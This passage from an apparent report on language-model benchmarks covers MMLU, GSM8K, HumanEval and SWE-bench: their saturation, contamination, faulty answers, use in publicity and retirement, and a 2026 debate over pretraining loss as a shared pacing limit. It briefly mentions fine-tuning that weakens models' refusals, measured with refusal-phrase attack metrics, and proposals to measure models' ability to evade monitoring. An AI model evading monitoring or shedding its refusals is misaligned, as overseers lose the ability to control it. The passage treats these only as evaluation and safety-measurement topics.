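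*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) adds that changing benchmarks interrupts leaderboards and can undermine developers' earlier claims. It also points out that replacing a benchmark is easier than it used to be, because models no longer need special training for each test. Testers can run a new one straight away on any older model that is still available.

Comparisons with older models on these tests are less useful than they look. PaLM had a calculator for GSM8K and later models didn't, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A score of 92% on MMLU only confirms that a 2026 model is better than Gopher, which was already clear. Two models can also be compared without sharing a test, because Ho and colleagues' capability scale links tests through models that have scores on several of them. The scale needs some models with scores on both old and new tests,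 but not every new model has to be tested on MMLU.

### Small models and base models

A very small model and a slightly better one will probably both fail every task in a difficult agent test, so the test can't show which is better. Base models also may not follow instructions at all. But given a few solved examples, a base model can answer an MMLU question or finish a HumanEval function. This may be why DeepSeek reported all three tests for its V3 base model but only MMLU in its original form for the chat model.

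The three tests still provide little information about the weakest models. Three of the four GPT-3 versions scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so a developer could improve a small model considerably without seeing any change in its score. Testers can reduce this problem somewhat by changing the protocol. GPT-NeoX did better on MMLU when the software compared complete answers instead of letters. On HumanEval, testers can allow a small model a hundred attempts instead of one, which gives them more successes to compare.

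Early in training, developers can instead follow the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss changes gradually as the model learns, whereas an MMLU answer is either right or wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after this stage of training.

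GSM8K is also becoming too easy for small models. Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters had effectively solved it before any reinforcement learning. Hugging Face dropped both MMLU and GSM8K from its leaderboard in 2024, although many of the models there were small. The tests' ability to separate weak models therefore explains some of their continued use, but less each year.

### Checking that a change did no harm

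Saturation matters much less when researchers want to know whether a model has got worse, because a model that scores 90% on MMLU can still lose many points.

*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) uses MMLU to check whether a model kept safe is also still useful. The software compares methods for keeping a model safe when customers fine-tune it on their own data, which can weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests even if the data are harmless. One of its safety measures counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score but be useless. It therefore also measures "utility" with MMLU and with MT-Bench, in which another model rates answers to conversation tasks. It uses GSM8K only as fine-tuning data.

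Researchers who compress models or train them to forget dangerous knowledge also report MMLU to show that the model kept the rest of its knowledge. The test suits this purpose because it is long. Suppose a change to a model flips 4% of its answers between right and wrong. On MMLU, that is about 563 questions. If the change did no overall harm, gains and losses should roughly cancel out, and luck would move the score by more than a third of a point only about 5% of the time. On HumanEval, 4% is about seven problems, and luck would remain a plausible explanation unless all seven were losses.

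An unchanged MMLU score is good evidence that a model can still pick the right answers, but its other abilities may have suffered. If the scoring software only compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, a model could start refusing harmless requests in conversation and keep its score. Averages can hide damage on GSM8K too. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, a Qwen model's solutions became far less varied after reinforcement learning, and it could no longer solve a few problems in any of its attempts. Someone who checked only the usual single-attempt score would have missed this.

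### What reviewers and customers expect

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they used benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Nearly all used scores to compare models, but what they did next depended on their job.

In research, a better score was often enough. One team leader said a paper wouldn't get published unless its method beat the benchmark. A doctoral student said reviewers reject papers without benchmark results, but also tend to reject papers that propose a new benchmark because they don't present a new method. If this is common, young researchers have more reason to use old tests than to build better ones.

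People working on products trusted the scores less. A software developer called MMLU's questions "awful" and had never seen a company base a product launch decision on a benchmark. A venture capitalist said public benchmarking had "become like propaganda". Across the interviews, a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it accepted. Many interviewees built their own tests, and some relied on people trying out the model.

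Another doctoral student said that people testing a language model's abilities use MMLU and similar tests "because everyone uses them". That may be a sensible reason, because popularity makes a test more useful for comparison even if its questions are poor. The student who had described the rejected papers said that with a shared benchmark "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". When Hardy and colleagues sorted passages from the interviews by topic, they found 18 about comparing models, four about customers who had asked for a benchmark, and none about using one purely because it was popular. People may not like to admit the last motive, and interviews with 19 volunteers can't show how common any of these motives are.

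The habit of relying on standard datasets is much older than language models. In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Kiri Wagstaff complained about researchers' "hyper-focus" on such datasets, especially those in an archive at the University of California, Irvine. She thought the archive had helped the field enormously but had also drawn too much effort towards the kinds of problem it contained. She quoted an editor who had complained in 1992 that researchers reported accuracy on the Irvine datasets without considering any larger task.

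Expectations about which tests to report seem to matter less to big companies than to academics who need a reviewer's approval. By 2025, developers of closed models had dropped MMLU from most of their announcements, which they could hardly have done if customers had insisted on it.

### Publicity

A percentage is easy to advertise, especially next to a human score. Google used MMLU this way when it announced that Gemini Ultra had beaten human experts by 0.2 points. Smaller companies can similarly advertise their scores next to those of their rivals.

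In *Reactor Mk.1 performances*, Dunham and Syahputra (2024) reported that Reactor, a model from their company, ARC, scored 92% on MMLU and 91% on HumanEval, higher than the models they listed from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. GPT-4o scored 90.2% on HumanEval, so Reactor's lead over it was about one problem. The MMLU score is 92% in the text but 92.9% in the table, and the paper doesn't describe the prompts, the number of examples or the software. Without those details, readers can't tell whether Reactor was better than GPT-4o or was tested under an easier protocol.

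The paper reports no human score. Its headline claim depends on readers knowing the rival models and recognizing the tests. A little-known company can make such a comparison for the cost of a few runs, which helps explain why the tests still appeal to newcomers. Established developers have less to gain from another score around 90%, and Anthropic opened its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 with finished work instead.

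### What makes a test disappear?

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to retire a benchmark. They cite MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval as examples of the first reason, saturation, and MMLU also as an example of a benchmark with too many errors. The right-hand column below applies all seven reasons to the three tests, using evidence from earlier sections.

| Reason to retire a benchmark | MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval |
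|---|---|
| Saturation | Applies to all three for the best models, most clearly to HumanEval |
| Contamination | Applies to all three, most of all to HumanEval |
| Unbalanced answers, so that always giving the commonest one scores well | Not a serious problem: one letter throughout would score roughly 25% on MMLU |
| Many wrong or unclear official answers | Applies to MMLU and, less seriously, to GSM8K |
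| A task that no longer matters or that models have solved | Arguable for school arithmetic and short functions |
| Assumptions that no longer hold | Applies to HumanEval if people take single functions to represent programming |
| Changes in the meaning of words or in social conventions | Possible for some of MMLU's law and moral questions |

San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds and don't argue that every benchmark they mention should be retired. They suggest that public bodies such as the European Union's AI Office could publish lists of retired benchmarks, with reasons and a way to appeal. They also recommend partial retirement when only some questions are bad. GSM8K-Platinum and MMLU-Redux already make this possible, but people can go on using the originals because nobody has the authority to withdraw a public test.

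According to San Joaquin and colleagues, AI companies have little incentive to retire tests that make their models look good, and test makers want to protect their earlier work and reputations. However, OpenAI did retire one of its own tests, SWE-bench Verified. It had released the test in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 real software problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and urged other developers to stop too.

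One of OpenAI's two reasons was faulty marking. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. The rate for the whole test is probably lower, because the audit covered only problems that o3 struggled with. But those 82 problems alone make up 16.4% of the test, so a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

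The other reason was contamination, which meant that a higher score could reflect better memory of the test. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of the test's problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it used memorized details of the software's release history to identify a setting that the hidden tests required but the description left out.

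HumanEval had similar faults for years, and no developer made a comparable announcement about it. One difference is that OpenAI tracks this kind of programming ability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, so a misleading score could affect a safety decision. Little now depends on whether a leading model scores 93% or 95% on HumanEval. A score of 80.9% is also more misleading than one near 100%, because it seems to leave a lot of room for improvement.

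OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that test as well. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. If that's right, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete fixes, the same weakness that EvalPlus found in HumanEval. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and didn't name another replacement.

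Newer tests can therefore be more realistic but also more flawed. SWE-bench Pro is much closer to a programmer's work than HumanEval, but a far larger share of its tasks are faulty than in MMLU, where the figure is roughly 6.5%, or in GSM8K, where Vendrow's team removed or corrected 9% of the test problems. Researchers have also had years to find the faults in the older tests.

SWE-bench Verified is still in use despite its own maker's announcement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed" but describes how Epoch AI runs it, on 484 of the 500 problems. Tests usually lose prominence in stages, as developers stop advertising them and leaderboards replace them, while researchers with other purposes keep running them.

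### The search for one comparable number

No later test appears in every developer's results table, as MMLU once did. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should all compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the stage that produces a base model (Pachocki, 2026). He also wanted developers to agree on limits they wouldn't cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

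For each token in a text that the model hasn't seen, the measure takes the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss doesn't depend on an answer key that could contain errors, can't be improved by lucky guesses, and works for base models of any size. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so other companies can't simply run the same test.

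Developers also divide text into tokens differently. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is ln 16, or 2.77. If the second splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its loss per token is 1.39, although it predicted the word no better. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would still have to agree on which text to measure it on.

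Kaplan replied in December that loss also has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argued that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening their models, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

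Pachocki anticipated some of this. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, his post mentions that companies are hard to compare and that progress also happens outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of that outside progress. Among open reasoning models with the same loss, ability rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar losses, but he still thinks the measure is very useful.

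Besides loss, Kaplan would measure a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He still published Anthropic's loss curve with his reply and said he was eager to work on shared measures.
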